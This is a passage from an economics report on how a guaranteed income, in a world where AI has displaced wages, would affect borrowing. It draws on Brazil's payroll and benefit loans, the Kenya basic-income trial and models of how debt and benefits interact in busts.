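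Brazil went into a deep recession in 2014. The less sophisticated public employees cut their card spending, which the researchers used as a measure of consumption, more sharply than others, largely because loan instalments took so much of their pay. Over 2010–2016 as a whole, their consumption was lower on average and more volatile. Yet they did not fall behind on their debts any more than other borrowers, so a regulator who watched only default rates would have missed the problem.

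This is the best evidence that safe loans can leave borrowers worse off, but public and private employees may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and card spending excludes cash purchases. The borrowers also earned about eight times the minimum wage on average, so the study provides little direct evidence about people on benefits. These borrowers could cut back on restaurants or clothes, whereas a family on R$400 a month would have to cut food.

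It also isn't clear how much of the damage came from deduction itself and how much from the sales campaign, though the campaign probably mattered a good deal. The banks had offered payroll loans for years without any sudden jump in borrowing. Before the campaign, only about 5% of people with payroll loans were paying 25% or more of their income in instalments. The legal limit was 30%, so most could already have borrowed more.

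### What separated useful loans from harmful ones

#### Price

Governments can cap the interest rate on these loans, but the right limit is hard to choose. In March 2023 Brazil's pension council cut the maximum rate on pensioners' deduction loans from 2.14% to 1.7% a month. Private banks stopped offering these loans within days, and the two big state banks followed, Itabira Online reported. The council raised the limit to 1.97% later that month.

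| Monthly interest rate | Instalment on R$2,000 over 24 months | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (Auxílio Brasil maximum) | R$125 | R$2,989 |
| 2.14% (pension loans before the cut) | R$107 | R$2,578 |
| 1.7% (pension loans after the cut) | R$102 | R$2,452 |

The cut would have saved a pensioner about R$5 a month on this loan, a small gain compared with losing access to it. The gap between the pension and Auxílio Brasil rates is much larger. Pensions are harder for a government to stop than payments to poor families, and lenders had competed for pensioners' business for decades. The Supreme Court is considering whether the pension authorities have the power to cap interest at all in *ADI 7759 / DF* (Nunes Marques).

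#### The share that lenders can take

As with seizure by creditors, a percentage limit protects poor people less than a fixed floor would. A Brazilian public employee on R$4,000 a month who pays the maximum 30% still has R$2,800, while a family that commits 40% of a R$400 benefit is left with R$240.

Raising the limit can also increase borrowing quickly. In 2022 Brazil raised the share of a pension that can be deducted for loan repayments to 45%, including 10% reserved for special credit cards. New loans to pensioners rose from R$11.3 billion in the first quarter to R$29 billion in the second, Brasil de Fato reported. The higher limit doesn't explain all of the increase, because the same measure also opened these loans to people on a benefit for poor older and disabled people. But many existing borrowers seem to have reached the old limit and been waiting to borrow more, or to have been contacted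 by lenders eager to tell them they now could.

#### Control of the payment and the data

Net1's case shows the danger of letting a company that pays benefits also sell loans, but public control is not enough by itself. Brazil's social security institute pays pensions and processes the loan deductions, and both it and the state data company that runs the system receive fees for the loans. *CGU alertou INSS sobre fraude e falha em empréstimos consignados* (A Gazeta do Acre, 2025) reports that federal auditors found one loan contract in four had been in dispute, in some cases over fraud, and concluded that the controls could not ensure accurate records.

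Deducting repayments from benefits makes fraud more harmful, because the pensioner loses the money first and has to dispute the loan afterwards. Extra identity checks can help but may exclude people. *INSS libera consignado sem biometria para aposentados* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Brazil's social security institute began letting pensioners authorise loans through its app with bank details instead of a fingerprint or face scan, and introduced new measures to trace where the money goes. The change helps people who struggle with the scans, but it might also make it easier for a relative who knows their bank details to borrow in their name. A safer arrangement would keep the agency that pays benefits out of selling loans and give every licensed lender the same access, with the recipient's consent.

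#### Whether the benefit outlasts the loan

Net1 lent for three to six months and knew when a child would turn 18 and the grant would end, so few of its loans could outlast the grant that repaid them. Auxílio Brasil's loans ran for two years, a period that included an election and a review of the whole register. A shorter loan is less likely to outlast the benefit, but its monthly instalments are higher. Repaying R$2,000 over six months at 3.5% monthly interest would take R$375 a month, almost all of a R$400 benefit.

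Alternatively, the law could cancel the remaining debt if the government ended the benefit through no fault of the borrower. Lenders would then bear that risk and charge for it. If 1% of borrowers lost the benefit each month and funding cost 1.07% a month, lenders would break even, before running costs, at a rate of about 2.1% a month. That is well below the 3.5% a month that families in Brazil could be charged while bearing the risk themselves. Lenders would also have a reason to consider whether the benefit was likely to last two years before making a two-year loan.

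## Accounts, credit records and access for people without wages

A guaranteed income would give nearly everyone a reason to have a bank account. It might help them much less in getting credit, because lenders now choose among applicants largely by their wages and by repayment records that wages made possible.

Financial inclusion means having and using accounts, payments, savings and credit on fair terms. It can be divided into four steps: having an account, using it to save and pay, being offered credit, and benefiting from borrowing. The Findex survey, which interviewed 145,000 adults in 141 economies, covers the first three (World Bank, *Global Findex 2025*, 2025). The figures below are for low- and middle-income countries in 2024. The first comes from a World Bank blog post and the others from *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

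| Step | Measure | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Having an account | Has one with a bank or mobile money provider | 75% |
| Using it | Made or received a digital payment | 62% |
| | Saved in an account | 40% |
| Being offered credit | Borrowed from a formal lender | 24% |
| Being better off | Not measured | – |

People can take any of these steps without reaching the next. In India, 16% of account owners had not moved any money into or out of their accounts for a year. The World Bank reports that most people who receive government payments in Arab countries get them in an account, but only 8% of adults borrowed from a formal lender. The Americans who received OpenResearch's payments gained a few points on their credit scores but did not clearly get higher credit limits. The Brazilian public employees who took out payroll loans borrowed cheaply, but many ended up with lower and less steady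 consumption.

An account can even leave people with less control over their money. In South Africa, new accounts for grant recipients made it easier for lenders to collect before the recipients could withdraw anything (Donovan, 2019). The paper's title, *'Financial Inclusion Means Your Money Isn't With You'*, comes from a community advocate there.

### From payments to savings

Government payments seem to bring people into the banking system. In the countries where the Findex survey covered these payments, 23% of adults received one, and 73% of those received it in an account, up from 62% in 2021. Klapper and colleagues also found that 43% of adults had opened their first account to receive either a government payment or a private-sector wage. That figure doesn't separate the two, but it suggests a guaranteed income could replace wages as a reason to open an account.

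Saving takes longer. *How Debit Cards Enable the Poor to Save More* (Pierre Bachas, Paul Gertler, Sean Higgins and Enrique Seira, 2021) examines a Mexican government program that paid cash transfers into recipients' savings accounts. Most recipients withdrew nearly all the money. The government then gave them debit cards in stages, so the researchers could compare people who got a card early with people still waiting.

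An earlier version of the study, covering more than 300,000 accounts, found no increase in saving for the first six months. During that time, people often used their cards to check that the money was still there. They checked less as they came to trust the bank and began to leave more in the account. After two years with a card, they had built up extra savings worth 2% of their annual income, or about a week's income. They did this by spending less, not just by moving cash they had kept elsewhere.

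A week's income would cover a small emergency but not a long gap between jobs. A broader review, described by Knight (2026) in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, combined 115 studies of 72 cash-transfer programmes in poorer countries and also found that the transfers increased recipients' financial assets on average.

### Monthly payments and lump sums in Kenya

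If people can't borrow, the timing of a payment may matter as much as its size. The charity GiveDirectly tested this in a large trial in rural Kenya, paying every adult in some villages and nobody in others. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after about two years. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of the charity.

The trial randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In 44 villages, each adult was promised about $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years. In 80 villages, adults received the same monthly payments for two years. In 71 villages, each adult received about $500 at the start, in two instalments. The remaining 100 villages received nothing. By the time of the survey, recipients in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount, but only those promised 12 years of payments expected more money.

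The table shows the differences from the villages that received nothing. Net revenue is what businesses, including farms, earned after costs other than the household's own labour.

| Form of payment | Number of businesses | Revenue | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly for 12 years | +14% | +41% | +52% |
| Monthly for two years | +5% | +15% | +27% |
| Lump sum | +20% | +72% | +65% |

The increases in the number of businesses and in revenue among people who received the two-year payments could easily be due to chance. The lump sums led to significantly more new businesses than the two-year payments, though the two cost about the same. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that lump-sum recipients did best, but their lead over people with the 12-year promise was not statistically significant.

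The promise of 12 years of payments doesn't appear to have led people to borrow against them. None of the three kinds of payment significantly changed household debt, and households with the 12-year promise owed less than those that got lump sums.

People without bank credit can turn to savings groups known as ROSCAs (rotating savings and credit associations). Members pay into a common pot at regular intervals and take turns receiving the whole pot. If 12 neighbours each pay in $10 a month, one of them gets $120 every month. The first to collect has in effect borrowed from the others, while the last has only saved. The group needs no bank or credit score because the members know each other.

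People promised payments for 12 years put an extra amount equal to about a fifth of those payments into these groups, a much larger increase than among the other two sets of recipients. This result comes from a 2022 phone survey that asked about the previous three years. The two-year payments had ended by then, so part of the difference may reflect who was still receiving payments.

### Why a lump sum can stand in for a loan

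A loan lets a person spend future income now. A lump sum does the same without a lender, which matters most for purchases that are useful only if made all at once, such as a market stall and its first stock.

Suppose a stall costs $500. An adult who receives $0.75 a day and saves all of it would need about 22 months to buy one. With a loan at 2.5% a month, the same person could open the stall immediately but would have to hand over every payment for about 32 months. Payments that lasted only two years would end before the debt was cleared, while 12 years of payments would be enough to repay it, if a lender trusted that they would continue and had a way to collect.

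Banerjee and colleagues built a simple model that explains their results without any borrowing. Some households in the model can start a business that requires a large initial outlay, and savings lose value over time. If the outlay is almost as large as the lump sum, lump-sum recipients invest at once and people with long-term payments save up and invest later. People with short-term payments never invest, because their extra income would end soon after they had saved enough. If the outlay is half as large, all three groups invest immediately.

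A lump sum is also safer than a loan for the recipient. During the pandemic, recipients lost the income gains from their new non-farm businesses (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*). Someone who had borrowed to start one of those businesses would still have owed the money.

A government could therefore let people take part of a guaranteed income in advance, perhaps a year's worth once a decade, to pay for a move or a course. This would help people whom lenders refuse, but they would have less to live on later. The results from Kenya also may not carry over to a rich country after displacement. Most of the new business income in the Kenyan villages came from retail, and a small business might earn much less where AI had already lowered the value of most work.

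### Judging borrowers without a payslip

American credit scores don't include income, so they wouldn't change immediately if payroll data disappeared. But lenders learned how those scores relate to default by observing borrowers who mostly had wages. Someone with an excellent record of paying bills from a salary might be unable to pay them from a guaranteed income.

Lenders can also ask to see an applicant's bank account, which shows when money arrives, how much goes to rent and debt payments, and whether the account is often overdrawn. Klapper and colleagues note that records of digital payments can support credit applications. The company that handles a benefit may have an advantage because it sees these records first. Net1, whose subsidiary paid South Africa's grants, told investors that its financial products would draw on recipients' "earning and spending patterns", according to Donovan.

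A payment that everybody receives says nothing about which of them will repay. Lenders can learn from a fact about an applicant only if it is more common among people who repay than among people who default, or the reverse. In symbols,

odds of default after seeing the fact = odds before × P(fact | default) / P(fact | repay).

Suppose 20 out of 100 applicants would default. Of the 80 who would repay, 64 have a steady wage, compared with 8 of the 20 who would default. The default risk is then 11% (8 of 72) for applicants with a steady wage and 43% (12 of 28) for those without one. If a lender has a funding cost of 5% and loses 80% of the amount owed on each default, its break-even interest rates are about 15% for the first group and 60% for the second.

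If all wages disappear and everyone receives the same payment, both probabilities in the formula are 1 and the odds don't change. At a 20% risk of default, the lender would have to charge everyone 25% unless it found another way to tell borrowers apart. The payment could still lower the overall risk. If the share who default fell from 20% to 15%, the break-even rate would be about 18%, well below the 60% for people who never had a steady wage but above the 15% for those who did.

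For people without wages, lenders would learn more from spending than from income. Suppose two people each receive $2,000 a month. One usually has $200 left the day before the next payment, while the other is overdrawn by the twentieth of the month. A lender would reasonably prefer the first. But the second may have had a large medical bill that won't recur. Applicants who knew what lenders wanted could also borrow from a friend to raise their balance temporarily. Transactions can reveal a person's religion or health, so lenders that used them would need limits on what they could consider.

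### What Brazilians outside formal payrolls pay

In Brazil, access to credit can depend heavily on the kind of income a person has. For *Consumer Loans, Heterogeneous Interest Rates, and Inequality* (2025), a working paper from the country's central bank, Bonomo, Cavalcanti and colleagues followed 1.3 million people from 2013 to 2019. Ordinary personal loans cost an average of 146% a year, compared with 28% for payroll loans, which lenders collect directly from a salary or pension.

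Informal workers, who have jobs outside the official payroll system, pay only about 3 to 4 percentage points more for a personal loan than similar formal employees. They are at a larger disadvantage with payroll loans, which they can't get at all because the bank needs an agreement with the employer. But 65% of people with payroll loans are retired, so lenders evidently don't need borrowers to have a job if they can collect from a reliable payment.

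The next table shows how much more lower-income borrowers pay than borrowers earning over 20 times the minimum wage. The ranges cover several ways of adjusting for factors such as age, location and loan size.

| Recorded monthly income | Extra interest on personal loans (points a year) | Extra interest on payroll loans (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77–88 | 2.7–3.6 |
| Up to 1 minimum wage | 46–61 | 2.6–3.3 |
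| 1–2 minimum wages | 28–44 | 2.4–3.0 |
| 5–10 minimum wages | 6–11 | 1.4–1.7 |

Borrowers with little or no recorded income pay much more than others for personal loans, but about the same for payroll loans, where the lender deducts the instalments from wages or a pension. This is probably partly because most people who get payroll loans have a pension or a secure government job.

Default explains little of the interest rate on personal loans. About 6% of these loans default, and banks paid depositors about 10% a year. Even if lenders lost everything on each default, they could break even, before running costs, by charging about 17% interest. Bonomo and colleagues found that poorer borrowers paid more than others with similar credit scores or predicted default, though they acknowledge that banks may see risks missing from the study's data.

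Weak competition seems to be one reason for the high rates. A reform that took effect in 2014 made it easier to move a loan to a cheaper bank. Afterwards, rates on personal loans fell by about 11 percentage points more in towns with several bank branches than in towns with one or none. People living on a guaranteed income could therefore face high interest rates even if they rarely defaulted, particularly if few lenders wanted their business.

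Expanding access to payroll loans would help only if it reached those who most need cheaper credit. In the researchers' model, opening these loans to every formal employee raised welfare by the equivalent of just 0.1% of annual consumption, largely because it still excluded informal workers. A guaranteed income would reach informal workers too, so letting lenders deduct instalments from it could greatly lower these workers' interest rates. It would also expose them to the dangers of benefit-secured loans.

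### If everybody had the same income

Suppose everyone receives $2,000 a month and nobody earns a wage. Four people each ask to borrow $3,000.

| Applicant | Essential costs each month | Left over | What else the lender can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired homeowner with no mortgage | $1,200 | $800 | A home to secure the loan |
| Former office worker who rents | $1,750 | $250 | Twenty years of repaid debts |
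| 22-year-old living with parents | $900 | $1,100 | No record, but parents who own a home |
| 22-year-old renting alone | $1,750 | $250 | Nothing |

Homeowners would have the least trouble borrowing. Assets would matter more because, with less wage income, people's ability to repay would differ mainly by what they owned. Many owners would have bought their homes with wages or inherited them, so access to credit would partly reflect how wealth was distributed before AI displaced much of wage income.

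The office worker and the second 22-year-old have the same income and costs, but a lender would probably approve only the office worker. That advantage would fade as the office worker's credit record aged and became a weaker guide to their present situation. The second 22-year-old's problem could last much longer, because people without a wage usually have to show they can handle credit by having had some already.

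The other 22-year-old could borrow if the parents guaranteed the loan. Relatives are already an important source of credit for people without work. In the Findex data, one in three wage earners with an account had borrowed from a formal lender in the past year, compared with just over one in seven account owners outside the workforce. Some of those outside the workforce may not have wanted a loan. But among people who borrowed, those outside the workforce were 16 percentage points more likely than wage earners to rely entirely on informal sources, such as family and friends. If nobody had a wage, relatives without assets would have little to lend, so having wealthy parents would matter more.

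People with unusually high costs would also lose out. A disabled person who spends an extra $300 a month on care has $300 less for loan payments, and a lender that looked at spending would see this. Equal incomes wouldn't eliminate default, because people would still face sudden expenses. To match the default rates seen in Brazil, Bonomo and colleagues had to assume that about 9% of households each year face an unexpected cost equal to almost a full year's income.

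Carers, casual workers and others with little or no recorded income would find it easier to borrow than they do now, because they would have a regular payment that any lender could verify. The biggest losers would probably be young people who came of age after the wages had gone, and well-paid workers who had not yet built up any assets, since lenders now favour those workers for their high salaries.

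Lenders could help young people start a credit record by counting rent and phone bills as evidence of repayment, or by starting with very small loans. If a borrower repaid a first loan of $200 over six months, the lender would have evidence that they repay debts, which a guaranteed income can't provide. Some of these borrowers would default, so lenders would make such loans only if they expected to earn enough from later, larger ones to cover the losses.

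## How a secure income can lead to more debt and larger crises

A guaranteed income could make borrowers less likely to default in ordinary years but more likely to default together in a bad one. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People with a safer income save less.
2. Lenders offer them more credit on better terms.
3. Household debt therefore rises.
4. When something later goes wrong, the extra debt and missing savings make the damage worse.

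Nobody has tested these premises on a large guaranteed income, so the evidence comes from other public insurance, mainly unemployment benefits and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. This evidence supports the premise about lenders fairly well. The claim that crises become worse rests mostly on one economic model, in which the effect is small.

### A model of households and banks

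*Unemployment Insurance and Macro-Financial (In)Stability* (Arslan, Degerli and colleagues, 2024) models the American economy with people who work from age 21 to 65 and can lose their jobs. They rent or buy a home, and they save partly in case their wages stop. Buyers take out fixed-rate mortgages, and banks set each borrower's terms based on their risk of default. Someone who defaults can't buy another home for an average of about seven years.

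The banks also lend to companies, which borrow to pay wages before they sell what they produce. When bank loans become more expensive, companies cut their workers' hours. The amount a bank can lend depends on its capital, because creditors won't fund a bank that has too little.

Arslan and colleagues compared economies with permanently different replacement rates for unemployment benefits. Benefits last half a year, so a 60% rate replaces 30% of a year's wages.

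| In normal times | 20% replacement rate | 60% replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage debt relative to GDP | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| Average down payment | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Mortgages as a share of bank assets | 45.7% | 47.7% |

When the replacement rate triples, the average down payment on a $500,000 home falls from $52,000 to $42,000, and households hold 3.3% less in financial assets. These changes are modest for such a large increase, but they leave households and banks less able to absorb losses.

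### Whether people would save less

Unemployment benefits arrive when a wage stops, so they serve the same purpose as savings. A basic income arrives every month whatever happens, and economists' models differ on how it affects saving. In *Negative Income Tax and Universal Basic Income in the Eyes of Aiyagari*, a payment to everyone of 20% of average income weakens people's motive to save for emergencies. In a model by Awal, a basic income also reduces savings, which pushes up interest rates. But in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (2021), people save more when a basic income replaces existing American benefits at the same total cost.

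The difference probably comes from what the basic income replaces. Many existing benefits rise when a household's earnings fall, but a flat payment stays the same. A family that received the flat payment in place of those benefits could have less protection in a bad year and good reason to save more. If the government instead added $12,000 a year to existing benefits, most people would have less need for emergency savings.

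### Whether lenders would lend more

Evidence from Medicaid suggests that debt can rise even if safer households don't want to borrow more. Bornstein and Indarte (2023), in *The Impact of Social Insurance on Household Debt*, studied the credit records of 10 million Americans from 2010 to 2021. During those years, most states opened Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. This made many more people eligible in some ZIP codes than in others, even within the same county, so the researchers could compare those ZIP codes.

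When the eligible share of a ZIP code's population rose by one percentage point, unpaid credit card balances rose by 0.46%, or about $17 per person. Lenders also raised credit limits, and people used a smaller share of them. Fewer people had debts in collection, and credit scores went up.

Bornstein and Indarte then used a model to separate the causes. In the model, the expansion raised card debt by a net 4.1%. Lower medical bills and changes in people's demand for credit would have reduced debt by 10.2%, but better terms from lenders raised it by 14.3%. Lenders cut rates because insured borrowers were less likely to default, and the lower rates encouraged people to borrow.

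By contrast, *The Effects of the ACA Medicaid Expansion on Household Borrowing* (Grodzicki, Brevoort and Hackmann, 2018) found that total debt fell among people with low credit scores in states that expanded Medicaid, compared with states that didn't. The paper used 5 million credit reports and found that these people owed less on mortgages and on other loans, even though they had better access to credit. The two results may be compatible, since one covers card balances across whole ZIP codes and the other covers all the debts of people with low scores. There is more agreement that insurance reduces unpaid bills. PBS reported on another comparison of states, in which people who gained coverage had $600 to $1,000 less non-medical debt in collection.

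#### Mortgages and Missouri's benefit cut

Arslan and colleagues compared US counties and found that new mortgages were larger by about 0.2 times the borrower's yearly income, or 10%, where unemployment benefits were near the top of the national range than where they were near the bottom. The pattern held after they allowed for lasting differences between counties and for changes at particular banks. But many states tie benefits to local wages, as Kessler pointed out, and growing wages can also push up house prices and make buyers borrow more. Hsu and colleagues' finding that lenders charge less where benefits are higher has the same weakness.

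Missouri provides a better test because its legislature cut benefits for reasons unrelated to the state's economy. In 2011, four state senators held up a bill to accept federal money for longer benefits. To end the dispute, lawmakers accepted the money but cut the state's regular benefits from 26 weeks to 20. The cut also automatically shortened a federal extension by ten weeks, so workers could collect for at most 57 weeks instead of 73.

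Arslan and colleagues compared Missouri with a weighted mix of other states, mainly Tennessee and Indiana, where mortgage lending had followed a similar path before the cut. They estimate that without the cut, the average new mortgage in Missouri would have been about 5% larger. The difference is about 0.10 times the borrower's income, or $6,000 for a borrower earning $60,000.

This is surprisingly large, given that only people out of work for more than a year would have used the lost weeks. The federal extension also ended in 2013, long before most of these borrowers would have repaid their mortgages. Missouri is only one state, and something else could have held back its lending after 2011. The episode is therefore better evidence that benefits increase borrowing than it is of the size of the increase.

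### Why a bust could do more damage

In the model, Arslan and colleagues create a boom by lowering banks' funding costs from 3% to 2% over ten years. The costs then jump back to 3% without warning, and unemployment rises from 5.5% to 7.5%.

| In the bust | 20% replacement rate | 60% replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in house prices | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| Fall in mortgage debt | About 7% | About 8% |
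| Foreclosure rate, all owners | Under 3% | Over 3.7% |
| Foreclosure rate, employed owners | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Fall in unemployed people's spending | 7.8% | 6.8% |

More generous benefits protect the spending of people who lose their jobs, but they make nearly everything else in the table worse, partly because households enter the bust with more debt. Suppose someone buys a $500,000 home with the average down payment just before prices fall. With the less generous benefits, the buyer owes $448,000 on a home now worth $423,000, which is $25,000 more than its value. With the more generous benefits, the buyer owes $458,000 on a home now worth $417,000, which is $41,000 more than its value.

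The other reason is that banks hold more mortgages and lose more on them. These losses reduce their capital, so they lend less and charge more. In the economy with generous benefits, the interest rate on bank loans rises by an extra 0.6 percentage points. Companies then cut hours, wages fall, more people default, and banks lose more capital.

#### The employed and the banks

Employed borrowers account for these results. They took on larger mortgages because a layoff had become less frightening, but those who keep their jobs in the bust receive no benefits and pay the taxes that fund them. With unemployment at 7.5%, there are about 12 employed people for every unemployed one, so the harm to the employed outweighs the help to the unemployed.

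To see how much banks contribute, Arslan and colleagues held the gap between banks' funding costs and lending rates constant, so that bank losses could not make credit more expensive. Generous benefits then no longer deepened the fall in output, and total spending fell less than with low benefits. House prices and foreclosures were still worse with generous benefits, but by a smaller margin.

This suggests that better-capitalised banks could remove much of the danger to the wider economy without any cut in benefits, although the researchers did not test such a policy. Comparisons between states may also miss part of the problem, because one state's generous benefits hardly affect the national banking system, while a national programme could weaken all the large banks at once.

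#### Help that nobody expected

The result reverses when the extra help is temporary and unexpected. In another version, the replacement rate is 40% until the bust begins, when the government raises it to 60%. Spending falls by 5.84%, compared with 6.52% if the rate stays at 40%. House prices and mortgage debt also fall less, and foreclosures rise less. Households did not expect the extra money, so they had not borrowed more in advance.

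Governments can't surprise people in every recession, so Arslan and colleagues don't recommend the policy. Americans received extra benefits after 2008 and again in 2020, so some may already expect them in the next recession.

#### How far to trust the model

The differences between the two economies are small. Tripling the replacement rate adds 1.2 percentage points to a fall in house prices that already exceeds 15%. The model assumes that only owners with negative equity default, because other owners would sell instead. Ganong and Noel found that more than three fifths of the defaulters they studied had positive equity. The model therefore leaves out many of the defaults that cash would prevent, and probably makes generous benefits look more dangerous than they are.

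There is little direct evidence for the harm to employed borrowers. In a 2010 survey, employed homeowners who would have received higher benefits after a layoff were more likely to be behind on their mortgages, but the result was only weakly significant. Hsu and colleagues found no such effect using more years of the same survey.

Arslan and colleagues also found that house prices and new mortgage lending respond about 10% more strongly to interest rates in counties with above-average benefits. The difference remains, but is less certain, when they compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. This fits the idea that benefits amplify housing booms and busts.

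The evidence is stronger for the general danger of leverage, meaning debt relative to income or to the value of the assets it financed. Arslan and colleagues cite research by Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who found that counties with more household leverage in 2006 had deeper recessions in 2007–2009. But those counties had taken on debt for many reasons, so the research doesn't show that safer incomes led to the deeper recessions.

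*Unemployment Insurance and Self-Fulfilling Business Cycles* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about benefits and stability, using a model of slumps that happen because people expect them. At the higher replacement rates typical of Europe, such slumps become unlikely, and unemployment insurance can make the economy steadier. Neither this model nor the previous one shows which effect is larger in practice.

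### Unsecured debt and bankruptcy

Public insurance could also increase defaults on credit cards and other unsecured loans. *Unsecured Debt with Public Insurance* (Athreya and Simpson, 2004) models American bankruptcy law. In the model, people who lose their jobs choose how hard to look for work, how much to borrow and whether to go bankrupt. Unemployment benefits replace half of their wages for up to six months. After that, the government pays them a minimum income equal to 10% of average earnings.

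| Change in public insurance | Average unsecured debt | Yearly bankruptcy rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,028 | 0.85% |
| Benefits replace 75% of wages | $4,292 | 0.90% |
| Many people can collect benefits for longer | $4,395 | 0.73% |
| Minimum income rises to 15% of average earnings | $4,353 | 0.99% |
| Minimum income falls to 5% of average earnings | $3,869 | 0.70% |

In the model, any increase in unemployment benefits raises debt, but bankruptcies rise when benefits replace more of a lost wage and fall when benefits last longer. People who go bankrupt can't borrow again for about four years, but this penalty hurts less when benefits are higher because they need credit less. Higher benefits also lead people to look less hard for work, so they stay unemployed for longer. Extending benefits has these effects too, but bankruptcies fall because a long, deep fall in income becomes less likely.

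The minimum income is the closest of these policies to a guaranteed income, and raising it produces the most bankruptcies. But people lose the minimum income when they find work, and they would keep a guaranteed income, so a guaranteed income should do less harm by discouraging job search. That harm would hardly matter if AI had removed most of the jobs. A guaranteed income would still weaken the penalty for bankruptcy, especially for people without a wage, who would have little hope of borrowing again even if they avoided bankruptcy.

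These are a model's long-run predictions. Bankruptcy filings fall sharply when people receive extra cash, as Indarte found when their mortgage payments were reduced. Both could be true, because that extra cash reached people who had already borrowed, while a permanent guaranteed income would also change how much people borrow.

### When more debt is harmful

More debt can be a sign that people are coping. *Can the Unemployed Borrow?* (Braxton, Herkenhoff and Phillips, 2020) found that after losing a job, people who still have credit available borrow, while those who have run out default and reduce their debts. Both groups use credit to keep up their spending. If a guaranteed income moved people from the second group to the first, total debt would rise and most of them would be better off.

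In Bornstein and Indarte's model, the Medicaid expansion is worth as much to households as a permanent 0.41% rise in consumption, even after they pay for it in taxes. Almost a third of the gain comes from cheaper credit.

Brazilian public employees who took out payroll loans ended up worse off without defaulting more, so neither total debt nor default rates alone can show whether borrowing has helped people. The price of the loans and borrowers' later spending are better guides.

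Some debt is reasonable for the borrower but harmful to other people. A buyer who makes a small down payment has little reason to consider that a foreclosure would lower the neighbours' house prices, or that the bank's losses would make loans more expensive for everyone else. Limits on mortgage size can reduce this harm. In *Housing Finance, Boom-Bust Episodes, and Macroeconomic Fragility*, highly indebted homeowners contribute disproportionately to swings in the economy, but rules that restrict risky borrowing also reduce households' ability to insure themselves.

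### One payer for every borrower

Workers have many employers, but everyone on a guaranteed income would depend on the same government. A lender usually relies on most of its customers keeping their incomes when a few lose theirs. It could not rely on this if they all lost their guaranteed income at once.

Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers who each owe $10,000. In one case, they live on separate wages, and each has a 5% chance of losing that wage in any year. In the other, they live on a government payment that has a 5% chance each year of stopping for everyone. When someone loses their income, they default, the lender loses 80% of what that person owes, and a new borrower takes their place.

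| | Separate wages | One shared payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average defaults a year | 5 | 5 |
| Defaults in a typical year | 3 to 7 | 0 |
| Defaults in the worst of 20 years | About 9 | Probably 100 |
| Average yearly loss | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss in that worst year | About $72,000 | Probably $800,000 |

With $100,000 of capital, the lender can survive 12 defaults in a year. If borrowers relied on separate wages, it would face 13 or more only about once in 700 years. If they relied on the shared payment, its average losses would be the same, but it would fail about once in 20 years, and its records would show no defaults until then.

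The lender could charge enough to cover the average loss and save that $40,000 each year. Starting with its existing capital, it would need more than 17 years to build up $800,000, and there is a 58% chance that the government would stop the payment before then.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Many people lose their wages at the same time in a recession, and AI could cause this on a larger scale. A government is also much more likely to trim a payment than to stop it. But even a small cut could matter if borrowers had little to spare. Someone who receives $2,000 a month, spends $1,750 on essentials and owes $200 in debt payments has $50 left, so a cut of more than 2.5% would leave them unable to cover both. If lenders applied the same affordability rule to millions of people with the same income, many would be in roughly this position.

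#### Safer payments and larger losses

Making the payment more secure would reduce the chance of a crisis but could increase its size. The borrowing formula shows that, at 5% interest, cutting the yearly risk of abolition from 10% to 1% raises the maximum debt a $12,000 yearly payment can support from $80,000 to $200,000. If people borrowed up to those limits and lenders recovered nothing after abolition, the average yearly loss per borrower would fall from $8,000 to $2,000, but the loss when abolition came would be two and a half times as large.

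A cut to the payment would also hurt people who didn't depend on it. Recipients would spend less in shops and on rent, and forced home sales would push down house prices. Banks would lose capital and lend less to everyone. A government that had cut the payment because it was short of money might struggle to rescue the banks.

### What could force a cut

A fall in tax revenue could make the income less secure. Most US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages, so AI could shrink the tax base just as more people needed support. Taxes on profits could replace the lost revenue, but profits tend to fluctuate more than wages. If one tax funded the whole programme and raised a fifth less one year, the government would have to borrow, find other money or cut a $1,000 payment to $800.

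Politics can cause a cut even when money is available. The dispute that shortened Missouri's benefits lasted just over a month. Twenty-six states also ended extra pandemic benefits early, mainly for political reasons. Alaska's governor cut the state's oil dividend roughly in half in 2016, after oil revenue fell. Each of these decisions affected all of a state's recipients at once.

Inflation can reduce what a government payment buys even if no one decides to cut it. Suppose prices rise by 5% in a year and the $2,000 government payment stays the same. The borrower's essentials now cost $1,837.50, which leaves $162.50 for a $200 debt payment. A lender might have classed the income as secure because the government never missed a payment.

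### What could make a cut less likely

Linking the payment to prices would solve the inflation problem. In the same example, the payment would rise to $2,100 and leave $262.50 after essentials, so a borrower with fixed instalments would find it easier to repay the debt. The government's costs would rise with prices, but so would much of its tax revenue.

A dedicated fund could protect the payment in years when tax revenue fell short. Paying for the whole programme from investment returns would take about $300,000 for each person receiving $12,000 a year, if the fund earned 4% after inflation. A reserve that covered only temporary shortfalls would cost much less. If tax revenue were a fifth too low for three years, $7,200 per recipient would fill the gap. The reserve would need to hold assets that kept their value in a slump, so it could not rely mainly on shares in the companies whose profits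 paid the tax.

A fund can also create a deadline for a cut. By law, Social Security can't pay full benefits once its trust fund runs out, which its trustees expect in the early 2030s. Unless Congress acts before then, the cut will reach every recipient at the same time.

Legal commitments make it harder to change the payment suddenly. The next legislature can repeal an ordinary law, but removing a constitutional guarantee would usually require much broader agreement. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its oil fund but not the dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to go through the normal yearly budget. A rule that any cut must be gradual and announced years ahead might be a useful compromise for lenders. Borrowers would then have time to repay or move somewhere cheaper, and lenders could stop making loans that would outlast the payment.

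### Occasional benefits and permanent payments

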